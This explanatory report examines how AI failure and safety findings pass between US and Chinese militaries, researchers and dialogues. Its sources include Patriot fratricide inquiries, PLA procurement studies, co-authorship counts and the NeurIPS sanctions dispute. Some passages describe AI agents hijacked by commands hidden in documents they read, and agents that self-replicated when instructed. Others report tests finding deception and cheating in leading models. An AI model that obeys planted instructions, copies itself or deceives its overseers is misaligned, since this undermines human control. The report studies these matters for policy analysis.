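Test reports are better evidence of actual performance. The Pentagon's operational test office sends Congress a public report each year on how major weapons performed in realistic trials. The report concentrates on large programmes, so small software purchases rarely appear, and in recent years officials have also received a fuller, non-public version. In May 2025 the defence secretary cut the office to 46 staff, about half its previous size. The Government Accountability Office's audits are broader, but they mostly examine whether the department manages AI properly, for example whether it has written guidance for buying AI. Auditors can check this without learning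 how often a particular model makes errors such as misidentifying a truck.

### What the Chinese army asks companies to build

Some of the most detailed open evidence on China comes from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which publishes requests so that companies outside the traditional arms industry can bid. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. They selected the requests with keywords and a language model, machine-translated them, and then read a large subset themselves.

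The requests can be surprisingly specific. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to collect news and social media posts and predict political events. But the set contains no classified requests and none for major weapons, and many of the projects are small experiments with deadlines of three to six months. Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether any of the products worked. They cite no individual requests because the documents are sensitive and no longer online, so other researchers must contact them to check a quotation.

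Counts of these documents are easy to misread. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, also from Georgetown University's CSET, found 2,857 notices of AI contracts awarded in those two years to 1,560 organisations, of which only 338 won more than one. The PLA may not publish every award, so the gap between 9,000 requests and 2,857 awards does not mean that most projects failed. CSET's earlier study, *Harnessed Lightning*, identified 343 AI contracts in a sample of more than 66,000 procurement records. That is about 0.5% of the records researchers could see, but it does not measure AI's share of Chinese military spending. The two studies covered different periods and used different methods, so the difference between 343 and 2,857 does not measure growth.

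A Reuters investigation carried by BusinessWorld, a Philippine newspaper, found PLA affiliates seeking and using Huawei chips, but Reuters could not verify all the tenders that an American research group had collected. The purpose of the research also matters. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026) uses the procurement documents to argue for restrictions on chips. People who study a rival's purchases mainly want to know what it will be able to do. A request for a new system is poor evidence of how the last one failed.

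### Papers from universities with military ties

Universities that work for the Chinese armed forces also publish research, because their academics need publications, as academics elsewhere do. Reuters reported in 2025 that researchers at Xi'an Technological University had used a DeepSeek model to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. The reported claim was about speed, and a commander would also want to know how many of the assessments were wrong.

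Some Chinese authors do write about weaknesses. In 2024, Sam Bresnick, one of the researchers behind the procurement study, reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare. He found defence experts worried about poor data, inadequate testing and whether commanders could trust the results. The articles are useful evidence of which general failure modes concern Chinese specialists, but they reveal little about particular systems, because authors with access to those would need permission to describe them. Authors who want money for research on a problem also have a reason to make it sound serious.

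### Votes and signatures

Governments also take public positions on military AI, and these are easy to count. The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits on the responsible use of military AI. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singaporean research institute RSIS, traces the decline in support from the two leading powers.

| Summit | States endorsing the text | United States | China |
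|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 45 by July 2026 | No | No |

The number of states recorded as signing the Spanish declaration depends on the date of the count. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reported 35 signatures from the 85 states attending. RSIS counted 40 later that month, and the list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) had reached 45 by July. The Dutch defence minister told Reuters that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", because none wanted to restrict itself while its adversaries did not.

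The positions are a weak guide to what armies do. The United States did not sign the declaration in Spain, but it publishes more about its rules for autonomous weapons than many states that did. China did not sign either, although Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* quotes a Chinese official at the summit promoting "human-centered military artificial intelligence". The declaration is not binding and, like the leaders' promises about human control, gives outsiders no way to check compliance. It also omits an expert commission's proposals for a permanent dialogue and a network of experts, which might have helped spread knowledge.

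United Nations talks have produced still less information about failures. In November 2026 about 100 countries backed rules for weapons with little or no human oversight, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). Participants agreed to continue talks for up to two more years. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported that a separate UN resolution on AI that month covered only non-military uses. PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* says Washington regards the UN as the wrong place to discuss military uses of AI. The next REAIM summit is due in Nairobi in April 2027.

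### How the Patriot failures became public

The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, offers a rare chance to follow a single failure from start to finish, which none of these sources does. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The software used fixed rules, unlike today's machine learning, but it labelled objects automatically and gave its crews very little time to disagree.

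On 23 March 2003, a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to base. The software had labelled the jet an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the battery's crew fired to protect themselves. A British inquiry, published almost 14 months later in May 2004, found that the software's description of such missiles was too broad, that the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, and that the battery's crew was cut off from its headquarters and poorly trained for the situation.

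On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after mistaking it for a ballistic missile. The American military released the results of its investigation 20 months later. Between the two shootdowns, the pilot of an American F-16 fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to him. Nobody was hurt, and there was far less public explanation of that case.

In January 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, released a summary of its review of the Patriot. It found that the system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly, that batteries received too little information from other sensors, and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. The full report did not become public. John Hawley, an army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot for decades, gave a longer account in 2017. He wrote that tests before the war had already shown that the software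 labelled aircraft unreliably, but that the army had not properly addressed the problem in design or training.

The public therefore learned the main causes within two years and some of the history after 14 years, partly because the failures were hard to hide. They killed members of an allied air force and of another American service, both of which had their own investigators and grieving families. If an automated system mislabels a truck belonging to an enemy or a civilian, there may be nobody with the power to demand an inquiry.

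The case also shows why secret operational records are so valuable. Some failures are so rare that only the armies using a system every day will see them. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the war, and Patriots shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000 missions. At that rate, a trial with 1,000 friendly flights would have had about a 5% chance of producing a shootdown, even if it had matched wartime conditions exactly.

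### What civilian research can tell an army

Armies increasingly start from models that civilians have already studied. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the PLA had built a military chatbot on Llama 2, a model that Meta lets anyone download. Chinese procurement requests mention DeepSeek models. An army can learn more from some kinds of civilian safety findings than from others.

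Safety methods transfer most easily. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for tools that test whether someone can fool an image-recognition system, for example by sticking a printed pattern on an object. It released them publicly in 2021, so anyone can use them, including engineers in the Chinese military. Users still have to supply their own images, so even if a tool works well on street photographs, only someone with the radar data can use it to test how a radar model performs in a dust storm.

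Failure modes found in civilian AI also affect military systems that share the feature causing them. For example, an army that builds an agent on a commercial model should assume that commands hidden in the text it reads can hijack it. Some of the PLA's requests describe software that crawls the web for material, and others call for "large foundation models". A system that combined the two would be exposed to such commands. An outsider can predict this fault from civilian papers but cannot confirm it, because the army might have added a filter or kept the model away from raw text.

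Findings about specific vulnerabilities are harder to apply to military systems. The published attacks on Alibaba's Qwen would be worth trying on a military agent that ran an unmodified copy, but further training or different instructions could make them fail and could also create new faults that no civilian has seen. Military copies may be slower to receive repairs because a model on a closed network does not receive updates automatically when its maker fixes the commercial version. Civilian researchers cannot find vulnerabilities in the rest of the system, such as its sensors or the threshold at which it raises an alarm.

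An army can learn what to look for from civilian incident reports, such as those on the Hugging Face attack, but the pattern of civilian incidents is a poor guide to war. In *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, Brennen (2026) of In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, analysed 169 incidents reported by news media between 1988 and 2021. No attacker was involved in 95% of them. Deliberate attacks should be much more common on a battlefield, where someone is trying to make the system fail.

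### Why little comes back

Civilian researchers cannot read classified military papers, although soldiers can read civilian ones. Ordinary contract terms also keep developers from learning how their models fail in military use. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes Pentagon rules that took effect in September 2026. Programmers may not enter non-public military information into AI services unless the services run on the Pentagon's own systems. Suppliers of proprietary software must guarantee that they will not use the government's data or prompts to train models outside the Pentagon.

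These rules protect secrets, but they also remove a common way for developers to find faults. If a commercial customer's prompt makes a model write dangerous code, the developer may be able to study the prompt and correct the next version, but it may never hear about the same failure if it happens to a military programmer. An employee with a security clearance might see the failure but be unable to describe it to the colleagues who train the model.

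Civilian developers envision a more balanced arrangement for themselves. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, describes a continuous exchange in several directions among companies, researchers and governments. Some military knowledge does reach outsiders, as with DARPA's tools. The September rules also encourage departments to share their code, with exemptions for sensitive work.

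### When safety institutes test in secret

AI safety institutes could narrow this gap because they work with both developers and security agencies. The American institute, now CAISI, set up a task force with the defence and energy departments in November 2024 to test models for national security risks. In a memorandum a month earlier, the president had ordered the National Security Agency to develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks.

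Secret testing can lead to safer public products. In August 2025 Anthropic and the US agency responsible for nuclear warheads announced a filter that detects dangerous questions about nuclear weapons. Government experts supplied a list of warning signs, and Anthropic used it to build the filter, which sorted 96% of conversations correctly in early tests. Ordinary users got the protection without seeing the list. If a military agent had a fault, an institute could similarly tell the developer what to repair without revealing where the army had found it.

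A rival would benefit only through a product it uses or a paper it can read. American users would get a repaired model, but a Chinese developer would learn nothing unless the institute or the company published the general failure mode. Secret testing could even widen the gap if it replaced open testing. An institute that once published its results might classify similar ones after partnering with a defence ministry, depriving scientists abroad of a source they had relied on. What rivals learn depends largely on whether institutes routinely prepare a public version of each result, as the Defense Science Board did for the Patriot.

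### Can an army describe a failure safely?

Officers have good reasons to keep failures secret. An enemy who knows that a recognition system misses vehicles under a certain kind of netting will use that netting. A company can often repair a chatbot within days, but an army may need months to change the software in hundreds of vehicles, and may be fighting during that time. A rival can also learn about a failure by combining small disclosures, such as a harmless remark about training, a contract notice and a photograph. An enemy that knows an army has lost confidence in its weapons may be bolder in a crisis.

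These arguments apply most strongly to the conditions that trigger a fault and less strongly to the kind of mistake involved, which an army can often describe on its own.

| Failure | What an army could publish | What it has reason to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| An air-defence system attacks friendly aircraft | Crews trust automatic labels too much, especially when cut off from headquarters | The speeds, heights and angles that produce the wrong label |
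| A recognition system misses vehicles | Accuracy falls in weather that was rare in the training data | Which weather, which sensor and how large the fall |
| An outsider hijacks an intelligence agent | The agent obeyed a command in a document it was summarising | The wording, the network and what the agent could reach |

The middle column would help any army with similar equipment, including a rival's, train its crews and plan its tests. An attacker could already have guessed most of it from the Pentagon's 2012 list of failure causes.

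Publishing even that much has some risk. If an army reports failures only after they happen, each report confirms that it uses that type of system and that something went wrong recently. NIST's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, another set of slides, proposes a channel for AI incident reports with identifying details removed. This works well when hundreds of organisations use similar products, but if an army owns the only system of its kind, readers will guess who sent the report. Allied armies could hide the source better by pooling their reports and publishing them once a year. Their crews would wait longer for the public version but could receive the classified one at once.

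## What publication and conference data show about exchange between researchers

Contacts between civilian researchers are far better documented than contacts between armies, because papers list their authors and where they work. Researchers at American and Chinese institutions regularly write papers together, but these joint papers are a small part of AI research, and few are about safety.

### How often Americans and Chinese write together

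Bucknall and colleagues provide the most direct count, which covers AI safety papers with at least one author at an American institution. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common country for foreign co-authors, and it was still first in 2022, the last year with complete data. Most of the papers had no foreign co-author. A paper by American, Chinese and British authors counts once for China and once for Britain, so adding up the countries' shares would exaggerate how international the research is.

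China ranks first partly because it has many more AI researchers than Britain. Americans would co-author more papers with Chinese colleagues than with British ones even if they had no preference for either country.

The pattern is similar for AI research in general. The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025) cites Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory data showing that researchers in the two countries wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in a decade, more than any other pair of countries. *AI entanglements*, by the Berlin-based China research institute MERICS, found nearly 37,000 joint papers between Europe and China from 2017 to 2022. That is about 6,200 a year, compared with about 4,600 for the United States and China. Europe is many countries and the two counts cover different years, so the comparison shows little beyond the fact that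 Chinese researchers have other partners.

WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* counts only papers at NeurIPS, the machine learning conference. The reporter Will Knight downloaded every paper from the December 2025 meeting and had Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, search the author lists for American and Chinese institutions. Of 5,290 papers, 141 (2.7%) had both, compared with 134 of 4,497 (3.0%) the year before. Knight calls the level fairly constant, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

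He checked as many results by hand as he could and warned that AI models make "surprisingly stupid mistakes" in this kind of work. One of his other figures looks too low. The search found that only 292 papers with Chinese authors featured the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, although Tsinghua University alone had 390 papers at the conference. Either the script used a strict test of what a paper "features", or it missed many papers and may have missed joint papers too.

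Researchers' employers are also a rough guide to who works with whom. A paper can count as joint because one professor has posts in both Beijing and Boston, while a paper by a Tsinghua graduate at Stanford and old classmates at Google counts as purely American. WIRED's *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* cites an estimate by The Economist that roughly half the papers at NeurIPS 2025 came from researchers with a Chinese academic background. Personal ties between the two countries must therefore be much more common than joint papers.

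Over a longer period, collaboration seems to have weakened. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years and told The Wire China that the US-China partnership in AI peaked in 2019. She sees research splitting into two clusters, one around each country. Knight's figures begin five years after that peak, so both findings could be right if collaboration fell and then settled at a lower level.

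The share of joint papers can fall even if their number doesn't. If Chinese researchers double their output and write as many papers with Americans as before, the joint share of their work halves. Authors based in China led 40% of the 40,000 articles the Association for Computing Machinery published in 2025, double the 2020 figure.

Probably few of the 141 joint papers were about safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory estimated that safety made up about 2% of AI research between 2017 and 2022. At that rate, about three of the joint papers would be on safety. Even if safety papers were five times as common at NeurIPS, there would be only about 14.

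### Using each other's work without writing together

Researchers can read each other's papers and download each other's models without writing papers together. Among NeurIPS 2025 papers, WIRED found 106 with Chinese authors that relied on Meta's Llama models and 63 with American authors that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen.

Researchers can produce safety findings about a rival country's open models by working on them directly. In December 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that AI agents built on Meta's Llama model and a Qwen model could make working copies of themselves without human help. The Llama agent succeeded in half the trials and the Qwen agent in 90%. The researchers had told the agents to copy themselves and given them the tools, so the result doesn't show whether the models would do so unprompted. No American had to take part in the work, and engineers at Meta could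 read the findings as soon as they appeared.

Peer review is another kind of contact that author lists do not record. When DeepSeek first described its R1 model in January 2025, it published little about safety. Outside referees, including an engineer at Hugging Face, reviewed the version that appeared in the journal Nature that September, and DeepSeek added material on safety in response to their comments. American developers usually publish longer safety reports with their leading models, but not through a journal whose referees can demand changes.

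Chinese researchers may also be publishing more on the subject. Knight, a well-placed reporter, said on a WIRED podcast that he had noticed "a lot more AI safety research coming out of China", but this is his impression rather than a count.

Citations are a wider measure of who reads whom. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) found that as relations between the United States and China worsened after 2016, Chinese scientists cited American work much less, but Americans cited Chinese work as often as before. If the same is true of AI safety, findings now spread less well from the United States to China than in the other direction. The study covers science broadly, and AI may differ because so much AI research appears free online within days.

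Citations are also an imperfect record of use. Researchers can cite a paper after reading only its abstract, and an engineer who uses a published method to fix a product usually doesn't write a paper.

### What investigations did to collaboration

In November 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. In several of its best-known cases, prosecutors accused professors of hiding Chinese posts or funding, not of stealing secrets. Around the same time the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much American medical research, began asking universities about grant holders with undeclared foreign ties. The department ended the initiative in February 2022 after several failed prosecutions and complaints that it treated scientists of Chinese origin as suspects.

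Flynn and colleagues are one of four groups of researchers who have tried to measure the damage. Jia, Roberts and colleagues studied the NIH investigations; Aghion, Antonin and colleagues looked at the effect on scientists in China; and Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed professors of Chinese descent in the United States.

| Study | People compared | Result | Does it cover AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flynn and colleagues | Ethnically Chinese students and scientists, and others | Students 16% less likely to choose an American doctorate and 4% less likely to stay afterwards; scientists in the United States 2% to 6% less productive | Science and engineering broadly |
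| Jia and colleagues | American scientists who had worked with partners in China, and those with partners elsewhere | Lower output and fewer citations after the investigations | No, life sciences |
| Aghion and colleagues | Scientists in China with past American co-authors, and those with European ones | Weaker papers and co-authors; a move away from American partners | Many fields, AI not separated |
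| Xie and colleagues | Survey of about 1,300 professors, no comparison group | 72% did not feel safe as researchers | Partly, with computer science among the fields |

Jia and colleagues needed comparison groups to separate the effects of the investigations from those of other events in these years, such as the pandemic. The pandemic disrupted the work of scientists with partners in other countries as well as those with Chinese partners. The comparison isn't perfect, since China closed its borders for longer than most countries.

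The effects on productivity are modest, but they are averages over large groups, and nobody investigated most of the people in them. The average can be small even if a few people stopped working with China altogether. The survey is better evidence of fear than of behaviour, and professors who felt strongly may have been more likely to answer.

None of the studies isolates AI, where there is reason to expect a different result. A biologist who loses an NIH grant may have to close a laboratory, while an AI researcher can often move to a company. Carnegie Endowment (2025) followed up a sample of 675 researchers who had papers at NeurIPS in 2019. Of 100 Chinese researchers in the sample who worked at American institutions that year, 87 were still at one in 2025.

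That result covers only people who had already succeeded in the United States, and the bigger loss may be among those who never came. A computer science professor at a leading public university told The Wire China that it had become very hard to find any applicant from Tsinghua or Peking University. Ren Mengye of New York University, who was communications chair of NeurIPS in 2025, told the magazine that people worry about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. He also said he saw "very few, if any" collaborations between the two countries. His impression may be right for the people around him, but the 141 joint papers show that it is too pessimistic for the field as a whole.

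### Who can travel

Since June 2020 the United States has refused visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the military. The rule keeps out some of the people most likely to know how Chinese military AI fails. But it makes sense for security, because the same people would be best placed to use American research for weapons.

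The two governments renewed their general agreement on scientific cooperation in December 2024 but restricted it to basic research. American officials said it would not cover critical and emerging technologies such as AI.

Organisers can't solve the problem just by leaving the United States. Some Chinese participants could not get visas for NeurIPS 2024 in Canada, according to Jiang's *NeurIPS, the ‘AI Olympics’, gets new hurdles in Canada*. Another large AI conference, IJCAI, met in Bremen, Germany, in August 2026. China had the most registrations, with 669 to Germany's 667, according to *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, a report by the Chinese technology news site 雷峰网. But the site's reporter saw far fewer Chinese participants than that at the conference. Bo An, a vice-chair of the programme committee, said this was largely because German visa officers in Guangzhou had refused many applications.

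China restricts travel as well. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, for fear that they would reveal secrets or that American authorities would detain them. Beijing has also stopped the founders of Manus, an AI start-up that Meta wanted to buy, from leaving the country, according to ThreatCluster's *China's AI Talent Exodus Sparks Boycott of US Conference Amid Sanctions Dispute* (2026). That site mostly collects other outlets' news, and the case concerns a sale more than research. Still, a researcher who has heard of it may hesitate to ask permission to attend a workshop on AI failures.

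When a researcher is refused a visa for a conference, someone else can present the paper and readers can find it online, but the researcher loses the informal conversation around it.

### The NeurIPS sanctions dispute

For a few days in March 2026, it looked as though the exchange of papers between rival powers might also stop. On 23 March the California-based foundation that runs NeurIPS released its handbook for authors. The new rules barred the foundation from providing services such as peer review, editing or publishing to organisations under US sanctions.

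Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* quotes NeurIPS's original clause, which covered only the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List and anyone the foundation reasonably believed to represent or be affiliated with a member of that list. But the link beside the clause led to a government search tool that also covers several other lists, so an author who looked up an employer there could wrongly conclude that NeurIPS had banned that employer.

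| | Narrow list | Broader lists |
|---|---|---|
| What it includes | Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons | The Commerce Department's Entity List and a list of companies with alleged ties to China's military |
| Main effect | Americans may generally not do business with anyone on it | Limits on particular kinds of trade or investment |
| Academic publishing | NeurIPS accepts no papers from members | No American rule against it |
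| Chinese members | 873, by Global Times' count | Huawei and Tencent, among others |

If Global Times' figure is right, the narrow list is more relevant to Chinese science than WIRED suggests when it describes the list as mainly for terrorist groups and criminal organisations. News coverage also mixed up the lists. An AI-generated summary attached to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) puts Huawei and SenseTime on the narrow list, but the Treasury lists them separately, as companies whose shares Americans may not buy.

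Chinese scientific societies reacted within two days. On 25 March the China Computer Federation (CCF) called on Chinese researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or review for it. It also threatened to remove the conference from its list of recommended venues, which Chinese universities use in deciding promotions. The Chinese Association of Automation and the China Society of Image and Graphics followed on 26 March.

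The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), which is close to the government, went further on 27 March. It stopped accepting applications for money to attend NeurIPS 2026 and offered to fund other conferences instead. It also refused to count NeurIPS 2026 papers as representative work in applications to its own programmes, although a national society in the researcher's field could still assess a paper and give it credit.

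Later the same day, NeurIPS announced that the restrictions applied only to the narrow list, Baptista reported for Reuters. In a statement on the *2026 Conference* page, the organisers apologised, blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, and said they had never meant to go beyond what the law required.

The boycott probably hastened the correction, but there were other pressures. The organisers first defended the rule as a legal requirement and said they were taking legal advice, so that advice alone might have led them to change it. Researchers outside China also objected. At least six scholars, one of them at the University of Illinois, publicly turned down invitations to be area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of papers. A computer scientist in Singapore with no connection to any listed organisation refused to review.

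The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* describes a similar case from 2004. The US Treasury had ruled that journals needed its permission to edit papers by authors in countries under embargo, including Iran and Cuba, but then reversed the ruling, which allowed an American engineering society to keep reviewing and correcting their work. A researcher at King's College London suggested that NeurIPS at least tell authors whether it had asked the Treasury for an exemption for sanctioned institutions.

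The revised handbook still requires the foundation to obey US sanctions. If the US government moved a Chinese university from a broader list to the narrow one, the university's researchers could lose access to the conference even if NeurIPS changed nothing.

### Whether the boycott lasted

CAST did not lift its measures after the apology. One researcher at a Chinese university told The Wire China in April that he still could not decide whether to submit. His co-authors worked in different places and faced different risks. Another researcher, a former area chair, said that many of his colleagues would stay away in case officials at home later judged a NeurIPS paper "politically incorrect". Scientific bodies had also begun asking the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make those conferences more competitive.

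The CCF seems not to have carried out its threat. *Conference Information*, a page in an unofficial directory of academic meetings, still listed NeurIPS with the federation's top grade in late May, though the page may have been out of date.

Submissions to IJCAI give some indication of how much such grades matter. After the CCF lowered the conference from its top category to the second, Chinese researchers still submitted more than 4,000 papers, over 60% of the total, and 541 of them were accepted. 雷峰网 concludes that people have overestimated the influence of the CCF's grades. This is plausible, but it rests on one year's figures, without an earlier year for comparison. A boycott also differs from a lower grade because it makes a paper risky for the researchers who wrote it, not just less valuable.

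The fortieth NeurIPS runs from 6 to 12 December 2026 in Sydney, with smaller meetings in Atlanta and Paris. NeurIPS (2026) announced in August that it had received 477 workshop proposals, significantly more than the year before, and had accepted 102. The October newsletter from NeurIPS (2026) lists 19 tutorials, 88 papers from journals and 13 invited speakers. NeurIPS did not break down the figures by country in either announcement, so a rise in proposals from Europe or Australia, where the conference now has sites, could hide a fall in proposals from China.

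One of the speakers at NeurIPS 2026 is Tie-Yan Liu, who heads the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing. According to 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026), he is the first person to give an invited talk at the main venue while working at a university or research institute in mainland China. He previously spent more than 20 years at Microsoft's research arm. The invitation shows that the organisers want Chinese scientists there, but it doesn't show how many came.

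Once the accepted papers for 2026 can be sorted by institution, the best baseline will be the count by Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025), who matched every paper at NeurIPS 2025 to its authors' employers. The Wire China reports that their analysis put China ahead of the United States for the first time. A fall in China's share in 2026 would suggest that the boycott worked, unless it also fell at similar conferences that had no dispute. Because the deadline for papers was in early May, six weeks after the apology, many authors had already done the work and may have preferred to submit it rather than waste it.

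### What a count of papers can't show

Co-authorship and citation data do not show whether a safety finding changed anything. Two students from different countries can publish a new defence against agent hijacking together while developers in both countries ignore it. An engineer in Hangzhou can use a paper from California to fix a product within days, and no publication database will record it.

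A better test would follow a particular finding into a rival's products. The hijacking competition described at the start makes this possible, because its organisers published 95 attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen and withheld most of the others. Somebody with access to the full set could run both groups of attacks on the next version of Qwen. Suppose 80% of the published attacks no longer worked, compared with 30% of similar withheld ones. General improvements to the model would affect both groups, so the difference would be good evidence that Alibaba's engineers had used the publication. This assumes the two groups were equally hard to defend against, which they may not have been, since the organisers chose what to release.

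The same test would be impossible for military agents, because outsiders can't run attacks on them. Publication data can show that a university with military ties has published on adversarial attacks or unreliable sensors, and even that it cited an American paper on the subject, but not whether anyone changed a weapon as a result.

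## What scientists' dialogues and joint reports have achieved

Publication databases also omit meetings where Chinese and Western experts discuss AI risks without writing a paper together. These meetings have produced signed statements, research agendas, a glossary and private memos. These documents mostly express shared judgements about which dangers matter and contain very little new information about how AI systems fail.

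### Five statements by senior scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together leading AI scientists, mainly from China and the West. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University started the dialogues in 2023. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) lists five meetings, each of which led to a statement.

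| Meeting | Main message |
|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Nobody should build systems that can copy or improve themselves without approval, seek power or deceive their makers |
| Venice, September 2024 | Governments should prepare for emergencies, demand evidence of safety from developers and support research on verification |
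| Shanghai, July 2025 | Governments should set red lines, and researchers should work on systems that are safe by design |
| London, April 2026 | Countries should cooperate against AI cyberattacks and the misuse of biology |

The Oxford demand for safety spending is harder to check than its number suggests, because the statement, reproduced in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, does not define such spending. A company could count reinforcement learning from human feedback, which also makes its products more useful. The Venice statement, in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, comes closest to asking for an exchange of findings, since it urges experts and safety authorities to set up incident reporting. In London the scientists made a testable forecast, warning that within a year, attackers with limited skills and no state backing could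 master some of the hacking methods that states use.

The five statements are weaker evidence of wide agreement than they seem, because many people signed more than one. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a set of profiles, lists Yao as a signatory of the first three and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton as a signatory of the second and third.

The Beijing red lines may have influenced research. Nine months later, the Fudan University team that got AI agents to copy themselves used the phrase "red line" in the title of its paper. The title is only weak evidence that the scientists' statement prompted the experiment, because other people were using the phrase too. Unlike the statement, the experiment gave foreign engineers something to reproduce.

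The scientists attend as individuals, but some have access to officials. The Shanghai meeting took place alongside China's main government-backed AI conference. The *Special Edition* of Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reports that Hinton also discussed AI safety in private meetings during his visit.

### Reports that many countries can accept

The Singapore Consensus lists research problems that its contributors consider urgent. More than 100 experts from 11 countries, including policymakers, worked on the first edition in 2025, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. They grouped the problems into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems already in use. They also argued that competitors could cooperate on some of this work, as rival aircraft makers do on aviation safety. However, American and Chinese AI developers have no shared source of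 information comparable to the accident investigations that governments publish for aviation.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sorts research problems by policy area, which should make them easier for ministries to use. A laboratory can learn from the list which questions other experts want answered, but the list doesn't include those experts' findings.

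Countries at the Bletchley summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a series that surveys published evidence about the most capable AI systems. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations each nominated a member of the advisory panel, but the independent experts had the final say over the text (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). More than 100 experts contributed. The United States backed the first edition but not the second, although American scientists helped to write it.

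An engineer in Shanghai could find most of this evidence without the report. The report is more useful to an official who has no time to read hundreds of papers and would not trust a rival government's summary. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio said that several worries had been purely theoretical until the past year, when tests found early signs of deception and cheating in leading models. Officials can therefore learn about general failure modes from the report, but only after somebody else has published them.

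The report has also given people a common set of categories for AI risk (misuse, malfunction and wider effects on society). In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) proposes using these categories as the agenda for official US-China talks. Xiao Qian is a deputy director at Tsinghua and has long taken part in unofficial dialogues, so her article shows that Chinese experts use the report, but it doesn't show that the government does.

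In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists, chaired by Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, to study non-military AI. The Assembly's president said at a briefing transcribed by the United Nations that the panel would update members up to twice a year, but governments do not all want the same thing from it. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that before a UN conference on AI in Geneva in summer 2026, governments ranked help with building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The United States took part in the conference only at working level.

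Bengio helped found IDAIS, leads the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and co-wrote Bucknall and colleagues' study of where rivals could cooperate. Staff of the Safe AI Forum, which co-hosts IDAIS, also worked on that study. Because these sources share contributors, their agreement, for example that verification is a promising subject, is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent sources.

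### What American and Chinese experts do in private

The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua focuses on AI in national security. It began in October 2019 and had run for 11 rounds by January 2025, when participants described it in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defence, leads the American side. The teams met in third countries, or online during the pandemic, and published nothing for the first few years so that people could speak more freely.

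In the early rounds, each side wrote memos on how it understood the failure modes of AI. None of these groups is known to have come closer to a formal exchange of safety findings. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, considers the memos among the most useful things it produced. Some people in each country argued that caution was pointless because the other side did not understand the dangers and would rush ahead. The memos gave participants evidence against that argument. They are private, so outsiders cannot tell whether they contained anything not already in published research.

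The teams also played war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution wrote scenarios in which an AI error led to accidental escalation, without revealing which country had made the error. In later games, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and each learned which accidents the other feared most.

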